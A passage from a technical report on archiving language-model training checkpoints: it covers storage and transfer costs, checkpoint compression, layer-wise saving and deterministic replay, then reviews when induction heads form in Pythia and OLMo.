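Short steps also cause a problem at the start of a schedule like Pythia's. At ten seconds per step, the saves at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8 fall within the first 80 seconds, but Orbax needed 105 seconds to write one 70B checkpoint in the background. The program must either hold several checkpoints in host memory or make training wait. Waiting for all ten early checkpoints would delay each run by about 19 minutes. This short delay is worthwhile because the model changes fastest in this period.

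### Getting the files off the machine

Remote storage is often the slowest part of the path. Verma measured about 50 MB per second when writing to network storage, so a downloaded model of 152 GB took about 50 minutes to arrive. At the same speed, the 21.6 TB archive of 70B weights would take

21,560,000 MB ÷ 50 MB/s = 431,200 seconds, or about five days

The 6.9B weights would take 12 hours to download, and the full 70B training states would take 35 days. A faster connection shortens these times in proportion, so at 1 GB per second the 70B weights would take six hours. Researchers can also download fewer checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks on 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, and the weights of 27 checkpoints of a 70B model would take 21 hours to download at the slower speed. A researcher short of disk space can download one checkpoint at a time and delete each after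 measuring it.

The team running the training has a stricter limit, because it must copy each checkpoint off the machine before the local disk fills up. At 50 MB per second, one set of 70B weights takes 47 minutes to copy. If steps take ten seconds and the team saves every 1,000 steps, there is a new checkpoint every 2.8 hours, so copying keeps up. A full training state takes 5.4 hours to copy, so a backlog would grow throughout the run.

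Verma recommends writing checkpoints to a fast local disk first and copying them to network storage in the background. He also describes how files can be lost without any error message. Training programs often run inside a container, a closed-off software environment with its own temporary file system. A folder that appears to be on the shared network drive may belong to the container instead, in which case the save seems to succeed but the files are deleted when the container is removed. Checking where the folder is mounted before the run starts takes a few seconds.

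### Storage Buckets and deduplication

Hugging Face's ordinary repositories use Git, which keeps every past version of a file. This works well for published models but badly for files that change constantly, because deleting an old checkpoint from the current version doesn't free the space. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) introduced Storage Buckets, which keep no version history, and named training checkpoints and optimizer states as a main use for them.

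A team can copy a folder to a bucket with the sync command, which transfers only new or changed files. Running it again after each save uploads just the latest checkpoint. A trial option shows what the command would do without moving anything. Researchers can use the same command to download the files. Hugging Face can also keep copies of a bucket's contents near particular AWS or Google data centers, which speeds up reading from there.

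By default, sync only adds and updates files. With the delete option, it also removes files from the bucket that no longer exist on the training machine, which is dangerous for an archive. Many training programs keep only the last few checkpoints, as *SOLAR* does with its two. If a team syncs such a folder with the delete option on, the bucket will lose the early checkpoints as soon as the training program discards them. According to Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* documentation, deleted files can't be recovered. Reusing one file name for every save also destroys the earlier checkpoints, so each file name should include its training step.

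Buckets also avoid storing the same data twice. Their storage system, Xet, splits each file into chunks and uploads only those it doesn't already have. Hugging Face gives the example of successive checkpoints in which large parts of the model are frozen, so training doesn't change those weights. If a team fine-tunes only the last tenth of a model, nine tenths of each new checkpoint is already in storage. This makes the upload smaller for everyone, but Hugging Face bills only Enterprise customers based on the reduced size.

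In pretraining nothing is frozen, and Adam moves nearly every weight at nearly every step. Hugging Face gives no measured saving for that case, and there is good reason to expect almost none. Some 16-bit weights do stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, since small updates can disappear in the rounding. But a chunk is only reusable if every byte in it is unchanged. Suppose a chunk holds 10,000 weights, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of staying the same, independently of the others. The chance that the whole chunk stays the same is

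0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about one chunk in 22,000. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart will have far fewer unchanged weights than that. A team planning a pretraining archive should therefore budget for the full size given by the formula, unless it compresses the files in some other way.

A large saving from chunk deduplication would even be a warning sign, because it could mean the checkpoints are duplicates. In one of the faulty repositories for Pythia-2.8B, the checkpoints in each of two file formats were all identical, so deduplication would have reduced each set to roughly the size of a single model.

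### How often to save for crash recovery

Engineers have a standard formula for how often to save if the only purpose is to survive crashes. Let δ be the training time lost to each save, M the average time between failures and T the time between saves. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the run. A failure destroys, on average, half an interval of work, and failures come once every M, so they take up a further share T/(2M). Saving more often reduces the second loss but raises the first:

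share of time lost ≈ δ/T + T/(2M)

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young/Daly rule:

T = √(2 · δ · M)

In the most extreme case PyTorch's engineers considered, a large run fails every hour. Each save originally took 18.5 seconds of training time, so the best interval is √(2 × 18.5 × 3,600) = 365 seconds, or about six minutes, and the run loses 10 percent of its time. With local saving, which takes 2.3 seconds of training time, the best interval is 129 seconds and the loss is 3.6 percent. The real losses are higher because the machines also have to load the last checkpoint after a crash, and because a background save can't be used until it finishes. Including those times raises the losses to about 16 percent and 7 percent. The difference matches the 9 percentage points that PyTorch reports for its improvements.

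The formula can also give an interval that is too short to use. At 1.5 seconds per save, it gives 104 seconds, but those saves took about 135 seconds to reach remote storage, so the storage speed limits how often checkpoints can be saved.

The rule depends only on how fast the machines save and how often they break down, so it doesn't help a researcher decide which steps to keep. If a team moves to more reliable machines, the rule spaces the saves further apart, even though the model changes as fast as before. It also spaces them evenly, whereas models change fastest at the start of training.

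For a run of 143,000 steps at ten seconds each, with one failure a day and 18.5 seconds per save, the rule gives an interval of 30 minutes, or about 179 steps. The first save after initialization would come at step 179, by which time Pythia's schedule already includes eight. A team that kept all these recovery saves would have about 800 by the end. For a 70B model, the weights would take up 112 TB, more than five times what Pythia's schedule requires. With the optimizer state, the total would be 784 TB.

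It makes more sense to run two schedules side by side. On the first, the program saves the full training state at the interval the rule gives and overwrites earlier saves, so they never take up much space. On the second, it saves 16-bit weights at the steps chosen for research and keeps them all. Orbax supports this because it stores the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data as separate parts. Gaffney and colleagues note that users can usually ignore the last two when evaluating a model.

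### What size meant for the Pythia release

When EleutherAI released Pythia, it published the weights for all 154 steps but the optimizer states only for the last one. It left out the other optimizer states because they were large and it expected less demand for them, according to a March 2024 copy of the project's README on the Ecosyste.ms page *The hub for EleutherAI's work on interpretability and learning dynamics*. Researchers could request them by email.

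The eight original model sizes total 24.7 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained each of them on two versions of the Pile. In 16-bit weights, all their checkpoints come to about 15 TB. With optimizer states, they would come to about 107 TB. At today's public price, leaving out the optimizer states, which only a few groups would have used, lowers the storage cost from $1,280 to $183 a month. The weights alone take more than 15 TB in practice, since at least some repositories hold them in several file formats.

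This choice made forked-run experiments harder. An outside researcher could study any Pythia checkpoint but could not exactly resume training from most of them. Step 0 is an exception because Adam's running averages are still zero there, so the published weights are almost all that a new run needs. The independent researcher who investigated the 2.8B models restarted training from that step. Someone who wanted to fork the run at step 1,000, just before many circuits form, had to write to EleutherAI, retrain the model up to that point, or restart with the averages reset to zero. Resetting the averages would disturb training during the period the researcher wanted to study.

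## Ways to keep less: compression, partial saves and retraining

Leaving out the optimizer states, as EleutherAI did, makes an archive seven times smaller. Other methods can shrink it further, but engineers designed most of them for crash recovery, where a checkpoint is good enough if training continues normally after a restart. Interpretability research needs more than that, because measurements on the restored checkpoint should match those on the original.

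### Storing the differences between checkpoints

Most weights change only slightly from one checkpoint to the next, so a compressor can store one checkpoint in full and then store only how each later checkpoint differs from the previous one. The compression is lossless if the compressor can rebuild every original bit, and lossy if it can rebuild only an approximation.

The usual way to find the difference between checkpoints is to compare the old and new versions of each weight bit by bit and mark where they disagree. Waddington and Constantinescu (2025), in *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, did this for checkpoints from six models. The bits that set a weight's rough size rarely changed, while the lowest bits kept changing even near the end of training. Their compressor groups the stable parts and gives common patterns short codes, which reduced the files to just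 under 60 percent of their original size. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports 38 percent for later checkpoints of the 7B model Amber.

A bitwise comparison can make a tiny change look large. In one common 16-bit format, 1 and the number just below it (about 0.9995) differ in 11 of their 16 bits. *ULPack* (Ashok, 2026) instead counts how many positions a weight has moved along the ordered list of numbers the format can represent. These numbers are further apart for large weights, so an update that moves a small weight by many positions may not move a large one at all. The old weight therefore helps predict the count, and ULPack gives likely counts shorter codes. Ashok checked every restored file against the original byte for byte, so any interpretability measurement will give the same result on both.

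Compression shrank Pythia checkpoints to 64 percent of their original size on average, which would reduce the archive of weights for the 6.9B model from 2.1 TB to about 1.4 TB. The compressed files get smaller as the learning rate falls. For the 70M model, they went from 84 percent of the original size at the start of training to 52 percent at the end.

The first checkpoints are an exception, because the learning rate starts near zero and the first updates are tiny. For Pythia-1.4B, the difference between steps 1 and 2 took 0.45 percent of the space of a full file, compared with 72 percent between steps 512 and 1,000 and 79 percent between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Ashok's figures for the ten checkpoints from step 1 to step 512 add up to less than the size of three full ones.

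Dense saving still takes a lot of storage later in the run. The difference between two Pythia-1.4B checkpoints 1,000 steps apart takes about 9 bits per weight to store, and each doubling of the distance adds only about half a bit. Saving every 1,000 steps instead of every 2,000 therefore produces twice as many files, each only about 5 percent smaller, so the archive grows by roughly 90 percent. The lowest bits are nearly random, and no lossless compressor can shorten random bits. Checkpoints from reinforcement learning compress much better. Those of a 1B model, taken 200 steps apart, shrank to about 4.5 percent of their full size.

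When checkpoints are stored as differences, the program has to rebuild them in order, which can be slow. At the speeds Ashok measured for Pythia-6.9B, applying 100 differences would take almost ten hours on one processor core, or about 80 minutes on a GPU. Keeping a full copy every ten or twenty checkpoints would avoid most of that wait.

### Higher ratios and what they leave out

Some systems report much higher compression. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BITSNAP*, report a factor of 16 for the weights and 2 for the optimizer states. BitSnap compresses the weights losslessly. It uses one bit per weight to mark whether the weight has changed since a base checkpoint, and then stores two bytes for each weight that has. If a share p of the weights changed, the file takes 1/8 + 2p bytes per weight instead of 2, so the compression factor is

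2 / (1/8 + 2p) = 16 / (1 + 16p)

The maximum compression factor is therefore 16, when no weights have changed. Late in a GPT-2 run, BitSnap came close to 16 one step after the base checkpoint and stayed above 8 for the next ten steps. The factor is 4.7 if 15 percent of the weights have changed, and the file is larger than the original if more than 15 in 16 have changed. BitSnap suits a recovery system that saves every few steps. A research archive with 1,000 steps between checkpoints will shrink much less, because many more weights will have changed.

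BitSnap uses lossy compression for the optimizer states. It sorts the 32-bit values into at most 16 clusters and rounds each value to one of 256 levels within its cluster. Peng and colleagues report an effect of about 4.5 percent on the loss after a restart. A researcher who studies only the weights can ignore this effect. In a forked run, the rounding could affect the result, so the researcher should also restart an unchanged control run from the same compressed file.

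In *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints Based on Prediction*, Kim and Belyaev (2025) compress Pythia-410M checkpoints by a factor of about 90. They train a small neural network to predict each value from the values at and around the same position in the previous checkpoint. An arithmetic coder then uses about −log₂ p bits to store a value to which the network gave probability p, so a value given 97 percent probability takes 0.04 bits. During decompression, an identical network makes the same predictions, so the file doesn't need to include the network.

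This coding step is lossless, but its input is already approximate because Kim and Belyaev first apply an older method, ExCP, which sets small weight changes to zero and replaces the others with a few typical values. This approximation is a serious problem for research on gradual change. If a weight drifts slowly and every change falls below the threshold, the drift could disappear from the archive. If the program instead measures each change from the last restored version, the drift could build up unrecorded and then appear as a jump, which a researcher might mistake for a phase change.

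### Do features survive lossy compression?

Both studies tested whether training resumed well, not whether features or circuits stayed the same. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) comes closest to testing features. Duan rounded the weights of two finished models to between 8 and 4 bits, ran the original and rounded versions on the same text, and used an unchanged sparse autoencoder to read the features from both. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two versions correlated above 0.9. The table also gives the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error computed from the loss, where lower is better.

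| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M, features surviving | Pythia-70M, perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, features surviving | Gemma-2-2B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than before, but nearly a fifth of its features had fallen below the threshold. So a good loss after a restart is weak evidence that the features are intact.

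Rounding damaged weak features most. At 6 bits, 96 percent of the Pythia features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, but only 13 percent of those in the bottom quarter. This is a problem for checkpoint studies because a feature that has only begun to form is probably weak. Lossy compression could hide its first appearance and make it seem to form later than it did. Removing small weights damaged largely the same features, so the problem isn't specific to rounding.

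*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found milder effects when it compared 4-bit and 8-bit models with 16-bit originals. There were no drastic changes, and about as many neurons never activated as before. But counting inactive neurons is a coarse measure, because a neuron can stay active while the features it contributes to become less distinct.

Duan's results don't apply directly to compressed archives because they come from rounding whole weights, while ExCP simplifies the changes between checkpoints. Duan also did not test whether the damaged features kept the same causal role. The results depend on the threshold too, since 62 percent of Pythia's features survive 6-bit rounding at 0.9, but 80 percent do at 0.8. Lossless compression saves a third or more of the space and leaves the weights unchanged, so it's the better choice for weights that researchers will study.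 Anyone who uses a lossy method should keep some original checkpoints and repeat the planned measurements on both versions.

### Saving some layers at a time

Another way to save space is to write only part of the model each time. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, built a tool that joins layers from several checkpoints, with their optimizer states, into one file from which training can resume. In one test, they alternated between saving odd-numbered and even-numbered layers, which halved the storage. In another, they saved the first and last two layers every time and the others less often, which cut the archive for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1,800 GB to 420 GB.

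Restarting from alternating layers gave the same final loss as an uninterrupted run. With the sparser scheme, Qwen2.5-7B's final loss rose from 1.58 to 1.60 and its score on one set of medical questions fell from 89 to 84, while Llama's scores mostly rose.

In later work, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, let the training run determine when to save each layer. At every step, the program measures how much the layer's weights W have moved relative to their size:

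u(t) = mean |W(t) − W(t−1)| / mean |W(t−1)|

LayerCheck adds up these values and saves the layer when the total reaches a threshold, normally 0.001, or after 1,000 steps at the latest. In fine-tuning tests, it used up to 22.6 times less storage than LowDiff, a recovery system that saves the changes from every step. In one run with three simulated crashes, the final loss was within 0.54 percent of the loss from a run without crashes.

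That factor is relative to a system that saves at every step. For Qwen2.5-7B, LayerCheck wrote 1,205 GB during about 1,700 steps, the same amount of data as 11 complete checkpoints. A team could have used that space to save the whole model about every 150 steps.

For interpretability, the whole model is much more useful. Suppose a program saves layer 1 at step 1,000 and layer 2 at step 2,000. The restored model is

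(W₁(1,000), W₂(2,000))

but the training run only ever contained (W₁(1,000), W₂(1,000)) and (W₁(2,000), W₂(2,000)). Now suppose a head in layer 1 learns to pass along the previous token between those steps, and an induction head forms in layer 2 to use that information. The restored model has the induction head without the head that supplies it. A researcher would find a circuit that doesn't work, although the real model at step 2,000 had a working one.

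Training can still resume from such a file because the next updates correct the mismatch. The low loss afterwards therefore doesn't show that the file matched any earlier state of the model. The LayerCheck paper acknowledges that the combined model may never have existed during the run.

Each saved layer, however, contains the actual weights from one training step. Researchers can use it for measurements on a single layer's weights, such as the singular values that Conjecture tracked in Pythia, as long as the archive records each layer's training step. But the timing of LayerCheck's saves is a poor guide to new mechanisms. LayerCheck averages over all the weights in a layer, so a save doesn't show whether one attention head changed a lot or every weight changed a little.

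### Measuring during training

A team can also avoid storing the weights by taking measurements during training. For example, the training program could run the model on a fixed set of repeated sequences after every step and record how much attention each head gives to the token that an induction head would attend to.

These records are very small. Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads, so saving one 4-byte score per head at each of the 143,000 training steps takes 82 MB, about a quarter of the size of a single weight file. Computing the scores also adds little work to each step. A test set of 5,000 tokens is about 0.2 percent of the 2.1 million tokens in a training batch, and scoring it requires no gradients. Full attention patterns take far more space. For one sequence of 2,048 tokens, the patterns of all 144 heads would take about 1.2 GB at 2 bytes per entry, nearly four times the size of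 the model's weights. It therefore makes sense to save patterns only for short prompts, or to reduce each one to a score.

This approach requires the team to know what to measure before the run begins. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hindsight Logging for Model Training*, call it conservative logging and consider it best suited to later stages of development, when people know what data they will need. Interpretability researchers often don't, because they usually devise a score only after studying the finished model. They also can't run an ablation to find out why a logged score rose unexpectedly, because the weights from that step weren't saved.

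### Replaying part of a run

Garcia and colleagues propose hindsight logging as an alternative. Their system, Flor, saves checkpoints in the background during training and limits the slowdown to a level the user chooses, such as 7 percent. If the user later wants something the program didn't record, they add a logging command to the code, and Flor reruns the relevant part from a saved checkpoint. Garcia and colleagues found this orders of magnitude faster than restarting from scratch. *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (2023) describes FlorDB, a later system that extends the method to projects with many runs and versions of the code.

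For research on training, a team could save the full training state every few thousand steps and retrain only the stretches that turn out to matter. While retraining, it could save the weights at every step or try new measurements.

An exact replay needs the full state, the same batches in the same order and the same random numbers. It also needs the computer to do its arithmetic in the same order, because computers round after each operation. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 again after rounding, and so does adding another 0.003. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, which is enough to move 1 up to the next number, 1.008. So

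(1 + 0.003) + 0.003 = 1

1 + (0.003 + 0.003) ≈ 1.008

A GPU splits long sums into thousands of parts and combines the results in an order that depends on the hardware and on how the work is divided. The order slightly changes the gradients, which changes the weights and then the next gradients. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in effects this small end as meaningfully different models. When the independent researcher retrained Pythia-2.8B, dividing the work differently among the GPUs changed the weights more than using different training data did.

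Fixing the random seed is easy but doesn't guarantee bitwise-identical results, a distinction that AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* also makes. PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces operations whose results can vary, and stops with an error if it has no replacement. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes that the mode's guarantee covers only one PyTorch release on one platform. This may be enough for a lab that replays a run on its own machines soon afterwards, but an outside group with different GPUs can't rely on it.

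Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model whose training anyone can replay exactly. They fixed the order of every sum, including those that combine gradients from different GPUs. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps, and a user can reproduce any step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU. These measures made training 5.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times slower on eight.

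An inexact replay can still be useful if researchers treat it as a new run that branches off from the original. They can check how far it has diverged by continuing to the next saved checkpoint and comparing the weights. If the weights match exactly, the steps in between almost certainly match too. If they don't, the replay may show how a mechanism tends to form, but the timing applies only to the new run. The dense Pythia-160M run follows its original even less closely because it started from a new seed.

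### Is it cheaper to retrain or to store?

The following comparison is this text's own arithmetic. It covers 10,000 steps of 2.1 million tokens each, with 104 saves. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 to run the model and 4 to compute the gradients. Donaghy and colleagues measured ordinary PyTorch at about 40 percent of a nominal 10¹⁵ operations per second on each H100 GPU, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations. For a model with N parameters, retraining therefore takes

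6 × N × 10,000 × 2,097,152 ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) seconds of GPU time

| Model | Retraining the 10,000 steps | Storing 104 weight files | Monthly price at $12 per TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 14 GPU-hours | 33 GB | $0.40 |
| 6.9B | 600 GPU-hours | 1.4 TB | $17 |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 600 GPU-hours needed to retrain the 6.9B model cost about $1,200, enough to store the files for almost six years. The storage time is the same for the 160M model, because both costs grow in proportion to the number of parameters. With Open-1B's slower arithmetic on eight GPUs, retraining the 6.9B model would take about 4,100 GPU-hours. A team that knows in advance which 10,000 steps it wants to study should save them the first time.

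Replay makes more sense when researchers don't know in advance when the interesting change will happen. Saving the 6.9B model's weights every 50 steps throughout the 143,000-step run would take 39 TB and cost about $470 a month. Saving the full training state every 1,000 steps takes 14.9 TB and costs $179 a month. Retraining any 1,000-step stretch from a saved state takes 60 GPU-hours, or $120 at the same assumed price, so the sparse archive is cheaper if researchers replay no more than about two stretches a month. Scores logged during the original run can help them choose which stretches to replay.

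## When induction heads form

Induction heads are the best-studied example of a mechanism that forms within a short stretch of training. Researchers know how they work, can score them at any checkpoint, and can use two training settings to predict roughly when they will start to form. In some public models, the heads start to form before the first saved checkpoint.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

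From the activation at each position, an attention head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum runs over position i and every position before it. This formula, called the softmax, makes the weights positive and ensures they add up to 1. The head then multiplies the value from each of these positions by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the total to position i.

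In the earlier example, A B C A B, the two heads work together as Barez and colleagues explain. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The activation at position 3 then encodes both that the token there is C and that B came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B produces a query that matches the key of any position marked as following a B. Position 3 has such a key, so it gets most of the attention. The head copies C from there to the last position, which raises C's score as the next token.

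The induction head depends on the mark left by the earlier head. Without it, the key at position 3 could reflect only the token C, and nothing would link it to B. The two heads have to be in different layers because the induction head reads what the earlier head wrote.

The rule works for any tokens, including sequences the model has never seen. Researchers therefore test for induction heads with random tokens, which rule out ordinary knowledge of language as an explanation. They take n random tokens, usually 50, repeat them once, and measure how much attention a head gives to the token that followed last time:

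prefix-matching score = (1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1 to 2n

With n = 50, position 51 repeats the token at position 1, so the score counts the attention from position 51 to position 2. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

The score only measures where a head attends. An induction head must also copy, meaning its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

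### The bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked these scores through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Their team at Anthropic had already described induction heads in two-layer models. For this paper, they studied 34 transformers, using dozens of snapshots for many of them, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads.

It also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to improve its predictions. The measure was the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which is positive when the extra 450 tokens improve the model's predictions. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 early on, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there for the rest of the run. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th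 token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The loss also fell much faster, which left a small bump in the loss curve, the only one in the run. A bump visible in the loss curve suggests that the change affected predictions on a lot of ordinary text.

The changes in individual predictions fit how induction heads work. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

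One-layer models showed none of this, as expected if induction needs two layers. Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation further by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learned its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The change gives a single layer the information that normally requires a previous-token head. With it, one-layer models developed strong in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier. These results suggest that induction heads and in-context learning are linked, and don't merely happen to form at the same time.

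### Causal evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

The strongest evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning comes from ablations of small models. In attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the bump to the end of training. In small models that also had MLP layers, the ablations showed that the heads contribute to in-context learning. They were weaker evidence that the heads account for most of it, because attention and MLP layers working together could also produce in-context learning.

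Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so their case there rests mainly on timing and on examples of heads doing more than literal copying. The timing evidence was also less precise for these models. They had only about 15 snapshots each, so two changes can seem simultaneous even if one came well before the other.

The bump might mark the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Induction heads and other sources of in-context learning could then both result from that ability, without one causing the other. More snapshots would not rule this out. The constant gap of 0.4 after the bump doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same, because the loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, and keeping the same gap may take new mechanisms.

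Later work has narrowed the claim. In-context learning also refers to few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied Pythia and GPT-2 models, among others, and found that much of this ability depends on function-vector heads, which pass on a compact description of the task. These heads are distinct from induction heads, although the two are correlated. This finding doesn't contradict the ablations in small models, which measured the loss late in a text rather than few-shot accuracy. But it means that a rise in prefix-matching scores doesn't show when few-shot learning develops.

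### A formula for the date

Published figures for when induction heads form range from 64 million to several billion training tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that most of this variation comes from how much text a model processes per update.

They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the number of sequences per batch and tokens per sequence. Each run had 30 checkpoints: two in the first million tokens, then one every million up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. For each run they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight segments to the curve: flat, rising and flat again. They dated emergence to the first bend, where the score starts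 to rise and the heads are still much weaker than at the end of the rise.

They added six Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, and fitted one formula to all 35 models in which induction heads formed:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of updates before the rise begins, B is the number of sequences per batch, and C is the number of tokens per sequence. Model size isn't in the formula because it made no measurable difference. Since the model reads B × C tokens per update, the number of tokens it has read by then is

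N = U × B × C = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size therefore means that induction heads form after 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient, so each update makes more progress, but not twice as much. As a result, two groups using different batch sizes can report very different token counts for the same event. Checkpoints spaced by tokens will also miss the change if the spacing comes from a run with a different batch size.

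Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include B × C, which varies by a factor of several thousand. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and used it to predict the number of updates for the rest, it explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation.

They also repeated six settings with three random seeds each. The table compares the formula's predictions with the average results, converted from the logarithms reported in the study.

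| Sequences × tokens in each | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Tokens read by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 × 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 × 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 × 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 × 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 × 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula gets the overall trend right, but individual predictions can be off by more than a third. Changing the seed matters less, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 2 to 16 percent.

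The team trained all its models with the same peak learning rate, so the formula can't predict how a different rate would change when induction heads form. The models also all learned from natural English with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a different vocabulary size would probably change the timing.

### The dates for Pythia and OLMo

Pythia uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives

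U = e^13.26 / (1,024^0.37 × 2,048^0.62) ≈ 390 updates

N ≈ 390 × 2,097,152 ≈ 0.8 billion tokens

This falls between the saved steps 256 and 512. The formula's coefficients are rounded, and the more precise values that Aoyama and colleagues also give move the date to about step 410. If the error were as large as the worst ones in the table, the date could be anywhere from about step 290 to step 620.

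Step 390 is not an independent prediction, because the fit included six Pythia models. A separate fit covers the six settings in the table and excludes Pythia. Its average coefficients give about step 330, so the rough timing doesn't depend on including Pythia.

The first OLMo models used about 4 million tokens per step, twice the largest amount in the study. Assuming 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that the rise would begin around step 300, or 1.3 billion tokens, and before step 500 even with an error of the size seen in the table. The first published checkpoint after initialization is from step 1,000, so OLMo's checkpoints can't show induction heads starting to form. Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia because they found no other public family with checkpoints early enough.

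Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, provides a check on the Pythia date. Xu measured induction in Pythia 1B by dividing a head's attention to the correct token by its average attention to other positions. For the head that ends up strongest, this ratio was 0.2 at step 256, 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000. Xu counts a head as an induction head once its ratio reaches 50, so this one formed between steps 512 and 3,000. Xu reports a date of about 6 billion tokens.

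In another measurement from the same paper, the highest ratio of any head in Pythia 1B was already 125 at step 1,000, while the highest ratio for a randomly chosen target was 7. At least one strong induction head therefore existed after 2.1 billion tokens. The 6 billion figure is higher because the measurement behind it skipped from step 512 to step 3,000.

Together, these results suggest that the rise begins around step 400 and mostly happens between steps 512 and 1,000, where the standard schedule saves no checkpoints. The standard checkpoints can therefore show that the heads formed, but not the shape of the rise. The retrained Pythia-160M run has about ten checkpoints between those steps. At least in the 1B model, induction heads seem to form earlier than steps 1,000 to 2,000, when some researchers expect them to form in Pythia.

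Olsson and colleagues place the window several times later in training, at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This is partly because they marked the whole period in which in-context learning improved, while Aoyama and colleagues marked the start of the rise in attention. Different batch sizes could also explain some of the difference.

### How much repetition a model needs

An induction head helps a model only if its training text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is how often a token reappears within the same sequence. Reliability is how often the reappearing token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C A B, both A and B reappear, and B follows A both times.

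The researchers trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text, setting both the share of tokens that were repeats and the reliability of those repeats, meaning how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. When 10 percent of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed at a reliability of 30 percent or more, but not at 10 or 20 percent. At 10 percent reliability, they never formed, even when 90 percent of tokens were repeats. Reliability mattered more than the share of repeats, which makes sense because a head that usually copies the wrong continuation raises the loss.

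Longer sequences of natural text contain more repetition, and models trained on sequences of 4, 8 or 16 tokens didn't develop induction heads within a billion tokens. In a separate test, the team kept batch size and sequence length fixed and changed only the share of sequences that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the score rose faster and higher, but it began rising at about the same time. So in these runs the amount of text per update mostly determined when the heads appeared, and repetition determined how strong they became.

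### Holding parts of the mechanism fixed

Checkpoints alone don't show which part of the mechanism delays the rest. To find out, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training with a method they call clamping. They supplied one part of the mechanism in finished form from the first step and observed how the rest developed.

The models were small, with two attention layers and no MLPs, and the task used pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters, each followed by a label, and then another example of one of the two characters. The model had to give that character's label. Labels were random in every sequence, so memorizing them didn't help. The models first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose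 quickly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues explain the wait with a simplified model in which the output is a product of three numbers, a × b × c, that should equal 1. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to

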